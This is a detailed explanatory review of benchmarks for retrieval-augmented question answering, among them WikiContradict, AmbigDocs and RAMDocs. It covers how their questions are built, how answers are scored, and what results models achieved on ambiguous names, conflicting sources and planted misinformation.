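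Wang and colleagues argue that including a false answer could do more harm than leaving out a correct one, so a model may do better to omit uncertain answers. On this view, giving only 1963 leaves the answer incomplete, but adding 1956 and 1998 may lead the user to believe something false. They made this argument when interpreting their results and did not measure harm to users. How much an omission matters also depends on what the user wanted, since someone asking about the professor gets nothing useful from 1963.

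The argument for leaving out a false answer is strongest when the model would otherwise present it as true. A model could instead write, "One page gives 30 May, but that is when the season ended." This takes more words, but it helps a user who has already seen the other date and lets them check the model's decision. The model may have rejected the source that was right, and leaving out its date would hide that mistake.

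*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) requires a model to give both contradictory answers, make clear that they contradict each other, and not prefer either. The benchmark has 253 questions based on contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged. The researchers checked 261 of these flags and confirmed 130, then wrote questions whose answer depends on which of two passages the reader believes. For instance, one passage says that three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and another says two. In 36% of the questions the contradiction is implicit. To find the number of survivors in one passage about the sinking of the *Lusitania*, for example, the reader has to subtract 1,195 from 1,959.

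Hou and colleagues graded five models by hand on 48 of the questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave correct responses 2.1% to 10.4% of the time. Most of the other responses gave only one answer or favoured one. When the prompt told the models to watch for contradictions, the best of them, Llama 3 70B, improved from 10.4% to 43.8%. Most of its gain came from explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On implicit ones, it rose from 5.9% to 17.6%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

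Hou and colleagues' rule suits cases where the documents give no good reason to trust one source over another. If one page gave the basketball player's birth year as 1963, another gave 1964, and no other evidence favored either, a model should report both years and say that the sources disagree. But applying the rule to 1998 would be misleading, because the player's 1982 college championship rules that year out. In that case, a model should answer 1963, and if it mentions 1998, it should explain why that year is wrong.

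Some systems remove contradictions before the model can weigh them. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, using a system called DebateGraph. Three copies of a language model debated a question for two rounds, using facts from a shared memory of past conversations, and a judge then gave the final answer. The researchers planted a plausible false fact for each of 122 questions and dated it 30 days after the conversation. When the retrieved facts contradicted each other, one version of the system passed on only the top-ranked fact, while the other passed on all of them, along with who had written each one and how much support it had.

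Passing on the contradictions raised word overlap with the correct answer from 0.116 to 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122, at nearly the same cost. The ranking favoured recent dates, so an attacker could push a lie to the top by giving it a later date. The expected behaviour for outdated information has the same weakness if a model prefers the newest source without checking that the fact has changed.

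The gains were much smaller in the experiment Khan and colleagues first planned. They had limited the search to 40 facts, which left out about three quarters of the planted contradictions, and the improvement on the affected questions was only 0.084. They obtained the larger figures after raising the limit to 200. In a further test with Wikipedia passages, the average gain was 0.032, too small to distinguish from chance, although it was clearer on questions where the search had found a contradiction. All the results come from one model, gpt-oss-120b, and giving it the whole conversation was still more accurate but required processing about 13 times as much text.

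DebateGraph passed the contradictions to the debating models, not to a user, and scored only whether the final answer was right. The results therefore support keeping 1998 available while a system works out its answer, but they don't show whether the system should mention it to the user.

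## How does AmbigDocs build its questions and score the answers?

AmbigDocs tests whether a model lists every valid answer to a question and names the entity each one belongs to. Each item pairs a question such as "What is the primary use of Lake Whitney?" with Wikipedia passages about different entities that share the name in the question. The benchmark treats its gold passages as accurate, so a model never has to reject one as false.

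Lee and colleagues generated the questions automatically because earlier datasets had few questions about shared names that came with supporting documents. They found only 111 in ASQA and 106 in QuoteSum, another set of questions with answers drawn from several sources.

### From a shared name to a question

Wikipedia's disambiguation pages list the articles that a name may refer to. Lee and colleagues took each page's name as a surface name and the subjects of the listed articles as its disambiguated entities. They skipped names with more than ten entities, and entities with more than 20 passages. They used 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, as the original RAG system did. Each name had 10.6 passages on average.

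For each name, they looked for two passages about different entities that were similar enough for one question to fit both. They measured this by n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. If n is the length of the longest run that appears in both passages, then:

relevance = n if n is from 4 to 9, and 0 otherwise

Passages that share a run of ten or more words are usually almost identical, so few questions would have different answers in each. Lee and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pair for each name, broke ties at random, and dropped the name if every pair scored 0. This gave them 67,294 pairs.

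For example, there is a Nengren Temple in Guangzhou and another in Jiujiang. The passages about them share a run of seven words, the temple's name followed by "is a Buddhist temple located". A question about when the temple was first established fits both passages. The answer is 1824 for Guangzhou and the Northern and Southern dynasties (420–589) for Jiujiang.

This rule favours entities of the same kind, because Wikipedia articles about the same kind of thing, such as temples, rivers or judges, tend to open with the same set phrases. A basketball player and a professor share fewer of these phrases, so the rule is probably less likely to choose them as the starting pair.

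To write the questions, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name, the two passages and two worked examples. They asked it to write a question that the passages answer differently and to copy the shortest answer from each. One worked example asks about the age range for membership in the Young Conservatives, which is "15 to 35" for the Czech organisation and "25 and under" for the British one.

The researchers then removed questions that left out the surface name, spelled out both entities or mentioned "the passage", along with questions whose two answers were nearly the same. For each remaining answer, they put the entity's full name into the question and turned the result into a statement, such as "Nengren Temple (Guangzhou) was first established in 1824". They kept a question only if a natural language inference model, which judges whether a text supports a statement, found that each passage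 supported the statement made from its answer. Of GPT-4's first 1,500 questions, 983 passed, and most of the rejected ones failed the inference check.

GPT-4 was too expensive to run on every pair, so Lee and colleagues used distillation, training a smaller model, Meta's Llama2-13b, to imitate it. They trained it on the GPT-4 questions that had passed the filters. The smaller model did about as well, with 66.6% of its questions passing compared with 65.5% of GPT-4's, and they ended up with 43,839 questions.

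### Finding the remaining answers

At this point each question had two answers, but many names have more than two entities. Lee and colleagues had Llama2-13b try to answer each question from the passages about the other entities. They kept a new answer only if it passed the inference check and the model had been confident when writing it. They measured confidence by length-normalised log perplexity:

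log perplexity = −(1/k) × Σ log p(token)

Here k is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and p is the probability the model gave to each token. The limit was 0.2, so if the logarithm is natural, the geometric mean of the token probabilities had to be at least about 82%. When an entity had several possible answers, the researchers kept the one with the lowest perplexity.

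These checks test whether a passage supports an answer, but not whether anyone would ask the question with that entity in mind. The question about the primary use of Lake Whitney has three gold answers, each for a different entity. The lake in Connecticut is a water source, and the one in Texas is a flood control reservoir. The third is Lake Whitney Ranch, a property under development as a youth camp, church camp and conference centre. Someone asking this question probably wouldn't mean the ranch, but a complete answer has to include it.

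### Size and quality

The finished benchmark has 36,098 questions covering 102,624 entities, with an average of 2.92 answers per question. About half the questions have two answers, 26.6% have three, and a few have as many as ten. The answers average 8.47 words.

Every question in AmbigDocs has at least two answers, so the benchmark can't test whether a model lists too many answers when a question is clear. Saparina and Lapata found this problem in their own model that lists answers.

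Lee and colleagues give the split as 60% for training, 10% for development and 30% for testing, both in the paper and on the dataset's website. But the paper's appendix lists 25,268 training questions, 3,610 development questions and 7,220 test questions, which is a split of 70%, 10% and 20%. The reported results use the 7,220 test questions, so the mistake seems to be in the stated percentages and doesn't affect the scores.

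Lee and colleagues checked 100 items by hand. In 4%, the language model had produced a wrong gold answer, usually while adding answers for the remaining entities. In another 2%, one passage discussed more than one of the entities. For example, the article on the Brazilian Francisco Prestes Maia also mentions a building called Prestes Maia, and the question was about the building. With a sample of 100, the true share of items with wrong answers could plausibly be between 1% and 10%. This error rate is small compared with the gaps between models reported below, but even a perfect system would lose some points.

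### Four scores based on matching words

AmbigDocs compares a model's answer with the list of gold answers and entity names. Three of its four scores use token recall, R(x, y), the share of the words in x that also appear in the model's answer y. The scorer first lowercases the text and removes very common words such as "to" and "the".

The scorer also removes the words of the surface name from each entity's name. If the surface name is "Hughesville" and the entity is "Hughesville, New Jersey", only "new" and "jersey" count. Otherwise a model could get a third of the credit for naming the entity by repeating a word from the question. If no words remain, the scorer looks for the entity's full name in the answer.

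For a question with m gold answers a₁ to aₘ, belonging to entities e₁ to eₘ, the scores are:

answer recall = (1/m) × Σ R(aᵢ, y)

entity recall = (1/m) × Σ R(eᵢ, y)

entity-answer recall (EAR) = (1/m) × Σ R(eᵢ, y) × R(aᵢ, y)

EAR multiplies the two recalls for each entity, then averages the products. A model therefore gets no credit for an entity if it leaves out either the answer or the identifying part of the entity's name.

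Lee and colleagues illustrate the differences with the question "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" The gold answers are "1829 to 1838" for Felix Grundy and "December 11, 1929, to December 1, 1930" for Joseph R. Grundy. After the scorer removes the surname, the identifying words are "felix" for one man and "joseph" and "r" for the other. Applying the formulas to the responses of the five models tested gives these scores:

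| Model | Response | Answer recall | Entity recall | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Names both men, each with his own dates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7b | Names Felix Grundy and gives his dates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama2-13b and GPT-3.5 | "Senator Grundy", with Felix's dates only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | One "Senator Grundy", with both sets of dates | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last response has perfect answer recall even though it treats two men as a single senator who served in the 1920s and "again" in the 1820s. Its EAR is zero because it identifies neither man.

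The fourth score, Disambig-F1, comes from ASQA, where Stelmakh and colleagues had a question-answering model play the part of someone reading the long answer. In AmbigDocs this reader is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained to pick short answers out of a text. It receives the model's response and a question with the entity's name filled in, such as "When did Felix Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" The scorer compares the short answer it extracts, âᵢ, with the gold answer:

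Disambig-F1 = (1/m) × Σ F1(âᵢ, aᵢ)

F1 here measures word overlap and falls if the extracted answer has missing or extra words. ASQA uses questions that people rewrote for each interpretation, while AmbigDocs only swaps in the entity's name.

Disambig-F1 can be low even when the response is right. GPT-4 gave Felix Grundy's dates as "October 19, 1829 to July 4, 1838", which is more precise than the three-word gold answer. If the reader extracts all seven words, three of them match, and the F1 is 2 × 3 / (7 + 3) = 0.6. If the reader also extracts Joseph's dates exactly, GPT-4's complete answer gets a Disambig-F1 of 0.8.

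### Sorting answers into five categories

An average score doesn't show how a model's answers fail. A model with an EAR of 0.5 may have answered half the questions perfectly and failed on the rest, or named one of two entities every time. Lee and colleagues therefore also sort the answers into five categories.

The scorer checks each gold answer and its entity separately. It counts the answer as given with its entity's name if both of these hold, where |x| is the number of different words in x after the usual removals:

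R(aᵢ, y) ≥ 1/|aᵢ| and R(eᵢ, y) ≥ 1/|eᵢ|

It counts the answer as given without the name if:

R(aᵢ, y) ≥ 2/|aᵢ| and R(eᵢ, y) = 0

An answer given with its entity's name needs at least one matching word from the gold answer and one from the name. An answer without the name needs two matching words from the gold answer, which Lee and colleagues require to reduce false matches. If the gold answer has only one or two words, the threshold 2/|aᵢ| becomes 0.5, so one matching word is enough.

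If p is the number of gold answers given with a name and u the number given without one, the categories are:

| Category | Rule | "Senator Grundy" example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | p = m | GPT-4 names both men with their dates |
| Partial | p is at least 1 but below m, and u = 0 | Mistral-7b gives only Felix Grundy's dates, with his name |
| Ambiguous | p = 0 and u = 1 | Llama2-13b gives Felix's dates without his first name |
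| No answer | p = 0 and u = 0 | None of the five models; "The context does not provide enough information" would qualify |
| Merged | Any other combination | Llama2-7b gives both sets of dates to one senator |

A merged answer can still include a name. "Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and again from December 11, 1929, to December 1, 1930" has p = 1 and u = 1, so it also counts as merged.

The thresholds are lenient. After removing repeated and common words, the scorer is left with five words for Joseph Grundy's dates, and one of them is "December". The sentence "Joseph R. Grundy took his seat in December" would count as answering for Joseph, though it doesn't give a year. EAR is stricter and would give it only a fifth of the credit for that entity.

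The "no answer" category also covers more than refusals. Lee and colleagues define it as abstaining, but the scorer assigns it whenever it finds no gold answer in the response. A response that gives only false dates would usually receive the same label as a refusal.

### Do the labels agree with human judgement?

To test the automatic labels, Lee and colleagues collected five models' responses to 100 questions. One author sorted all 500 responses by hand, and a second person with a background in language processing sorted 125 of them.

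The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.85 between the two people and 0.83 between the automatic labels and the author's. Lee and colleagues give both figures on their conference poster as the main evidence that the automatic method works.

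Most of the remaining errors come from matching exact words. The scorer treats "locomotive" and "locomotives" as different words, as it does "organisation" and "organization", and it sometimes labels an ambiguous answer as partial. The human agreement figure is based on only two people, one of whom helped design the categories. Outside annotators following the same instructions might agree less.

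Both kappas measure how consistently people and the program apply the five categories, not whether the categories cover everything that matters. None of the five is for answers that contain a false statement.

### What the 2024 models did

Lee and colleagues originally compared five models, which are now old. They ran four of them on all 7,220 test questions, but ran GPT-4 on a random 500 because of its cost. They instructed the models to answer "using only the provided context". They didn't ask for more than one answer or mention that the question might be ambiguous.

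Lee and colleagues used the three document settings described earlier, each with at most five documents: gold documents only, gold documents topped up with search results, and search results only. They also ran a control with one gold document per prompt, and repeated the gold-only test with two example questions and their complete answers in the prompt. The table gives the EAR for each.

| Model | One gold document | Gold only | Gold + retrieved | Retrieved only | Gold only, with two examples |
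|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.770 | 0.372 | 0.356 | 0.242 | 0.291 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.294 | 0.504 |
| Llama2-13b | 0.762 | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.166 | 0.288 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.764 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.167 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4 | 0.816 | 0.473 | 0.358 | 0.265 | 0.647 |

Without examples in the prompt, no model reached an EAR of 0.5, even when every document was relevant and contained a valid answer. When given only one document, all five models scored above 0.75, so they could usually find the answer in a passage.

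The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the single-document test was easier to pass. When only one entity was present, Lee and colleagues also accepted the surface name as identification, and every model's entity recall was at least 0.943. Answer recall is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on names. It fell from 0.855 with one document to 0.632 with several for GPT-4, and from 0.852 to 0.561 for Mistral-7b. The models did leave out valid answers when they had several documents, but much of the fall in EAR came from not saying which entity each answer was about.

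Disambig-F1 stayed between 0.613 and 0.656 even in the single-document test. This suggests that its practical maximum is well below 1, and that GPT-4's 0.289 in the gold-only setting is not as poor as it looks.

The categories show that models with similar scores failed in different ways. These are the gold-only results without examples:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
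|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7b | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama2-13b | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 3.1% |

GPT-4 and Mistral-7b had almost the same EAR, but GPT-4 gave both complete and ambiguous answers more often. Mistral-7b usually named the entity but often covered only one. All five models merged entities in roughly a fifth of their answers.

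Surprisingly, Llama2-13b did worse than the smaller Llama2-7b. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models' greater knowledge may bias them towards one entity or answer, but they didn't test this, and GPT-4 doesn't fit the pattern. Answer length is another possible explanation. Llama2-7b averaged 53.9 words per answer, Llama2-13b 32.7, and GPT-3.5 17.9, which is hardly enough to describe two or three entities. EAR tends to reward longer answers because they have more chances to match the gold words. Disambig-F1 may favour shorter ones, since the reader model can have trouble finding the right phrase in a long text.

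### How much was the prompt to blame?

Adding two examples raised GPT-4's share of complete answers from 38.9% to 58.6% and cut its share of merged answers from 21.0% to 12.8%. The answer in one example opens with a statement that the passages mention two Griswold Houses, then gives the location of each. GPT-4's entity recall rose by 0.200 and its answer recall by only 0.094, so the examples mainly improved how well its responses identified the entity for each answer.

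The examples didn't help every model. Llama2-7b's EAR fell from 0.372 to 0.291, and GPT-3.5 still gave a complete answer only 10.1% of the time.

Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2025) tried even simpler changes in *CORG*. They gave Llama2-7b several AmbigDocs passages about different entities and compared ways of signalling that more than one answer was possible. The most effective small change was to make the question plural. For example, "2019 World Ice Hockey Championships host country?" became "2019 World Ice Hockey Championships host countries?" This question has two answers because Slovakia hosted the main championship that year and Canada hosted the junior one.

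| Change to the prompt | Entity recall | EAR | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.368 | 0.217 |
| One worked example | 0.484 | 0.376 | 0.182 |
| A sentence warning that the question may be ambiguous | 0.530 | 0.383 | 0.276 |
| Plural question | 0.689 | 0.427 | 0.280 |
| Plural question and warning | 0.656 | 0.515 | 0.306 |

With the plural question and the warning together, a weak 2023 model scored higher on EAR than GPT-4 had with the original prompt. A low score on AmbigDocs can therefore result from a prompt that doesn't make clear that the user wants several answers. Giving only one answer is still a failure in ordinary use, because people who don't realize a question has two readings won't phrase it in the plural. The plural also often made the model give several answers when only one document was present. AmbigDocs can't be used to measure this problem because it has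 no questions with a single answer.

### Newer models

There appear to be no published AmbigDocs scores for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The most recent results with the same metrics are from *CORG*, which tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. With all the documents in one prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.201 on Disambig-F1 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.106. Mistral-7b did best at 0.259, close to the 0.248 it scored in the original study.

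Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues say larger models score poorly because they find most of the answers but often omit the details that identify the entity. Some of the paper's scores may be unreliable, though. Several models, including Llama 3.1 70B at 0.106, have exactly the same score on AmbigDocs as on an extended version with extra documents, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

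Models from the same period scored higher under a different rule. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 AmbigDocs test questions to three models and counted a response as correct if it contained every gold answer and no listed wrong answer. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B was correct on 54.2% of questions, GPT-4o-mini on 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B on 41.2%. Because this rule doesn't require the response to name the entities, a merged answer can pass, so these figures can't be compared with the 38.9% of GPT-4's answers that were complete.

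*DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) is the closest test of a later model family, Qwen3, which was also released in 2025. Its questions combine ambiguous names with several steps of reasoning, and models have to search Wikipedia themselves, so the results reflect search and reasoning ability as well as the handling of shared names. Because of these differences, and because it scores answers as sets of entities, its results can't substitute for AmbigDocs scores.

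How current models would do on AmbigDocs is therefore unknown. The low scores may no longer apply, since even the 2024 models improved when the prompt made the desired format clear.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Entities in AmbigDocs are easier to tell apart than they often are on the web, because the prompt puts the title of the Wikipedia article, such as "Nengren Temple (Guangzhou)", before each passage. In the *CORG* experiments, Llama2-7b's EAR fell from 0.368 to 0.299 when some documents gave an answer without the detail that identifies the entity.

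The gold-only setting also assumes a very good search. When Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues searched Bing for the AmbigDocs questions, the top ten results contained only 32.7% of the gold answers. They used GPT-4 to classify the relationships between the results, and on average 12.4% were conflicts, in which documents gave different answers for the same entity.

AmbigDocs has no planted documents of that kind, and its scores don't directly penalise a false addition. EAR and the five categories depend only on which gold answers appear, so GPT-4's answer about the two senators would still be complete, with an EAR of 1, if it also mentioned an invented third one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer could also get full marks if it swapped the two men's dates, but they saw no such case in 600 responses they read. Disambig-F1 may catch some false additions, but only if they lead the reader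 model to a wrong answer.

Adding false documents wouldn't be enough without changing the scoring. *CORG* extends the benchmark to AmbigDocs+, which includes texts that GPT-4 wrote to attribute one entity's answer to another. One falsely states that Canada hosted the main 2019 ice hockey championship. But the model is asked to report all the answers, including false ones, with references so that the user can judge. And because "Canada" is already a gold answer for the junior championship, a scorer that matches words would look for it anyway.

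Lee and colleagues did use one measure of precision, called K-precision. It is the share of the words in a model's answer that also appear in the documents it received:

K-precision = (words of the answer found in the documents) / (all words of the answer)

All five models had K-precision scores of at least 0.84 in every document setting, so they mostly reused words from the documents and invented little. K-precision is useful for detecting answers with no basis in the text, but it can't detect false documents. In the Michael Jordan example, Document 3 gives the year 1998, so K-precision counts "1998" as just as well supported as "1963" and doesn't reward a model for leaving out the false year.

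K-precision also doesn't measure whether an answer combines words correctly. Almost every word in Llama2-7b's merged answer about Senator Grundy appears in the passages, but the answer wrongly attributes both terms in office to one man.

K-precision can even rise as the answers get worse. When GPT-4 received only search results instead of only gold documents, its K-precision rose from 0.898 to 0.934, although its EAR fell sharply. One likely reason is that five retrieved passages usually contain more text than two or three gold ones, so an answer has more words to match. To penalise the false year, a scorer needs a list of wrong answers as well as right ones. Wang and colleagues added wrong answers when they reused AmbigDocs questions for RAMDocs.

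## How does RAMDocs penalise false answers as well as missing ones?

RAMDocs uses strict exact match, which marks a response as correct only if it contains every valid answer to the question and none of the wrong answers on a separate list. Unlike AmbigDocs's scores, this rule penalises false answers, but it also makes high scores hard to reach.

### Building the document sets

Wang and colleagues took 500 questions from AmbigDocs and randomly kept one to three of each question's valid answers, since a real search often finds only some of them. They then used the Brave search engine to look up each entity's version of the question, cut the results into chunks of up to 100 words, and kept those that contained the answer. They gave each answer one to three of these chunks as supporting documents, so some valid answers have more support than others.

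The researchers made misinformation documents by applying the entity swap to further search results. They added up to two per question, along with up to two noise documents.

| Per question | Intended range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 1 to 3 | 2.20 |
| Supporting documents | 1 to 3 for each valid answer | 3.84 |
| Misinformation documents | 0 to 2 | 0.61 |
| Noise documents | 0 to 2 | 1.08 |
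| All documents | | 5.53 |
| Listed wrong answers | | 0.86 |

RAMDocs questions have an average of 0.61 misinformation documents each, below the average of 1 they would have if zero, one and two were equally likely. At least 39% of the questions therefore have none. On those questions, a model only has to find all the valid answers and ignore any noise.

The wrong answers also outnumber the misinformation documents. If each misinformation document contains one false answer, nearly three in ten of the listed wrong answers appear in no misinformation document, although Wang and colleagues describe the wrong answers as ones that only those documents support. A model is unlikely to give an answer it hasn't read, so these extra answers rarely affect the score.

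Some documents labelled as supporting an answer may not support it. AmbigDocs used an inference model to check that each passage backed up its answer, but Wang and colleagues describe only a check that the answer appears in the text. A chunk about the professor Michael Jordan could pass that check if it mentioned 1956 for some other reason.

The average valid answer has 1.77 supporting documents and the average wrong answer has 0.73, so counting documents often favours the valid answer. But when a valid answer has one supporting document and one misinformation document contradicts it, the count is tied.

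### All or nothing

For a question with a set of gold answers G and a set of listed wrong answers W, a response y receives:

score(y) = 1 if every answer in G appears in y and no answer in W appears in y, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the percentage of questions with a score of 1. In the Michael Jordan example, G contains 1963 and 1956, and W contains 1998.

| Answers given | Score | Reason |
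|---|---|---|
| 1963, 1956 | 1 | Both valid answers and no listed wrong one |
| 1963 | 0 | 1956 is missing |
| 1963, 1956, 1998 | 0 | 1998 is on the list of wrong answers |
| 1963, 1956, 1971 | 1 | 1971 is false, but it isn't on the list |
| 1998 | 0 | Both valid answers are missing, and 1998 is on the list |

RAMDocs gives no partial credit, so "1963" and "1998" score the same, although one is true and the other false. Wang and colleagues argue that a false answer can do more harm than an omission, but the scoring doesn't reflect this. Because the scoring rule ignores names, a response that swapped the two men's birth years would pass.

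The score depends on what it means for an answer to "appear", which Wang and colleagues don't define. They prompt the model to give a list headed "All Correct Answers", followed by an explanation. In their worked example, the list contains 1963 and 1956, and the explanation mentions 1998 but rejects it. A program that searched the whole response for wrong answers would mark this example wrong, so the check has to cover only the list.

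A system that answers in ordinary prose has no such list. It might write "The player was born in 1963, not 1998 as one page claims", which corrects the error but still contains a listed wrong answer. Simple text matching would therefore penalise a model for mentioning a source it had rejected.

### Why good systems get low scores

Suppose a system includes each valid answer with probability *r* and includes a listed wrong answer with probability *w*. If these events are independent, its expected score on a question with *m* valid answers is:

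expected score = r^m × (1 − w)

If a system finds each valid answer with probability r = 0.8 and gives the false one with probability w = 0.2, its expected score on questions with m = 2 valid answers is 0.8² × 0.8 = 0.512, so it passes only about half of them. With three valid answers, its expected score falls to 41%.

Treating the failures as independent is a simplification, because a model that notices an ambiguity may give every valid answer, while one that misses it may give only one. With the same three rates and two valid answers, the score could range from 40% to 80%, depending on how often the failures occur on the same questions.

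Under this formula, raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the expected score from 51.2% to 64.8%, while cutting *w* from 0.2 to 0.1 increases it only to 57.6%. When a question has several valid answers, strict exact match rewards completeness more than caution because the model has several chances to omit an answer.

A system can score low on RAMDocs even when most of the answers it gives are correct. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, their debate method MADAM-RAG scored 34.4%, although 68.6% of its answers were correct.

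A system that always gives a single answer normally can't score above 20% on RAMDocs, even if everything it says is true. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count 400 questions with more than one gold answer, and a single answer can normally pass only on the other 100.

Given this count, an average of 2.20 valid answers per question and a maximum of three mean that about 200 questions must have two valid answers and about 200 must have three. Across the whole distribution, the system with r = 0.8 and w = 0.2 would score about 50%.

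### The 2025 scores

Wang and colleagues tested three models on RAMDocs, on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions and on 1,000 questions from FaithEval, which tests whether models stay faithful to the text they receive. They scored all answers by strict exact match. The table compares answers from parametric knowledge alone with answers from a plain prompt containing all the documents.

| Model | Documents in the prompt | RAMDocs | AmbigDocs | FaithEval |
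|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 5.8% | 4.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | All | 32.6% | 54.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | None | 4.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | All | 20.6% | 41.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 2.5% | 1.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | All | 25.0% | 51.5% | 21.0% |

Wang and colleagues observed that models without documents tended to give only one valid answer. These models scored slightly higher on RAMDocs than on AmbigDocs, probably because a fifth of RAMDocs questions need only one answer.

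When given documents, all three models scored far lower on RAMDocs than on AmbigDocs. The number of answers can't explain this, because AmbigDocs questions have more answers, 2.92 on average. Under the independence formula, Llama's 54.2% on AmbigDocs corresponds to finding each valid answer about 81% of the time. At that rate, it would score about 64% on RAMDocs if nothing else changed, but it scored about half that.

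Misinformation is one likely cause, but RAMDocs also has noise, uneven support and text from the open web instead of matched Wikipedia passages. The comparison can't separate these effects. However, Wang and colleagues found in a controlled test with Llama that adding misinformation documents alone lowered the score sharply.

Wang and colleagues probably tested GPT-4o-mini on fewer than 500 questions, because its score of 2.5% would otherwise mean an impossible 12.5 correct responses. All of its scores are multiples of 0.5, which fits a sample of 200. With 200 questions, the margin of error on its 25.0% is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 4 for Llama's 32.6%. GPT-4o-mini's place between the two open models is therefore uncertain, although Llama's lead over Qwen is too large to be chance.

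### One right answer and a contradiction

The FaithEval questions come from its inconsistent-context subset, in which the documents contradict each other because some contain subtle factual changes. Each question has one correct answer, so there is no ambiguity to recognise. Under strict exact match, a model has to give that answer and leave out the false one.

Surprisingly, giving the models documents raised Llama's score by only 0.6 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 10. Wang and colleagues point out that a model without documents never sees the misinformation. A model that already knows the right answer can therefore do better without them.

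The prompt may have made this worse, because its instruction is to give "all possible correct answers" and its only example, the Michael Jordan question, has two. A model that follows this pattern too closely may list both the true and the false answer, which scores zero under strict exact match. Testing the same questions with a prompt for a single answer would show how much of the failure comes from the prompt.

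A model also fails under this rule if it reports the contradiction without choosing a side, which is the response WikiContradict requires. A benchmark of faithfulness to the documents could reasonably require the same response, so these FaithEval scores can be compared only with others that use Wang and colleagues' rule.

### Five open models in 2026

In November 2026, Lee, Eo and colleagues published RAMDocs results for five openly available models, all released in 2024 or 2025. They tested whether assessing the documents before answering helps. In the basic condition, the model received the first five documents. In the other, it first rated each document's relevance to the question from 0 to 5, then received the five highest-rated documents.

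Their scoring program counted a response as matching a gold answer if either contained the other, so "1963" would match "February 17, 1963". They also report scores under a one-way rule, which requires the response to contain the whole gold answer. Both rules reject a response that contains a listed wrong answer.

| Model | First five, two-way | Most relevant five, two-way | First five, one-way | Most relevant five, one-way |
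|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 20.6% | 17.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | 21.6% | 22.8% | 19.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 19.8% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 14.2% | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 12.8% |

All but four of these scores are below 20%, the most a system giving single answers can normally get. The prompt probably lowered the scores by asking for "a name, number, date, or short phrase" with no explanation. When Lee, Eo and colleagues instead asked Mistral-7B for every answer the documents supported, its score rose only from 18.2% to 19.6% with the first five documents and from 20.6% to 23.0% with the most relevant five. The instruction was therefore not the only problem, at least for this small model.

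Choosing documents by relevance raised the average score by about 1 point. It mostly removed noise documents, whose average number fell from 1.08 in the full sets to 0.62 in the selected ones, while the average number of misinformation documents fell only from 0.61 to 0.54. A page that gives the wrong birth year for Michael Jordan is highly relevant to a question about when he was born, so a relevance rating is unlikely to exclude it.

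### A shortcut in the document order

Lee, Eo and colleagues also found a flaw in how the released benchmark orders its documents. A correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 sets (95%), and the noise documents are mostly at the end. Random ordering would put a correct document first only about 70% of the time.

A model that relies only on the first document would therefore start with a valid answer on about 95% of the questions. A limit of five documents also helps more than it should, because it tends to exclude noise.

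Shuffling every set lowered accuracy with the first five documents by an average of 1.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.6). The five models had averaged 17.3% before the shuffle, so the order explains only a small part of their performance. But the shuffle changed both which documents the models received and their order, and the 1.4-point drop doesn't separate the two effects.

Wang and colleagues put every document in the prompt, so order could affect how much weight their models gave each document but not which ones the models received. The released order of RAMDocs is a bigger problem when testing a method that deliberately gives extra weight to early documents, because it would make the method look better at rejecting misinformation than it is. Shuffling the documents before each test removes the problem.

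### Why the scores from the two years don't compare

The most similar models in the studies are Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 32.6% in 2025, and the compressed Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 21.6% in 2026. The tests differed in several ways, so the 11-point gap is weak evidence of how the models compare.

| | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer requested | All possible correct answers, with reasoning | A short answer with no explanation |
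| Worked example | The Michael Jordan question, with two valid answers | Short examples of acceptable answer formats |
| Documents | All | At most five |
| Matching | Not specified | Either string may contain the other |

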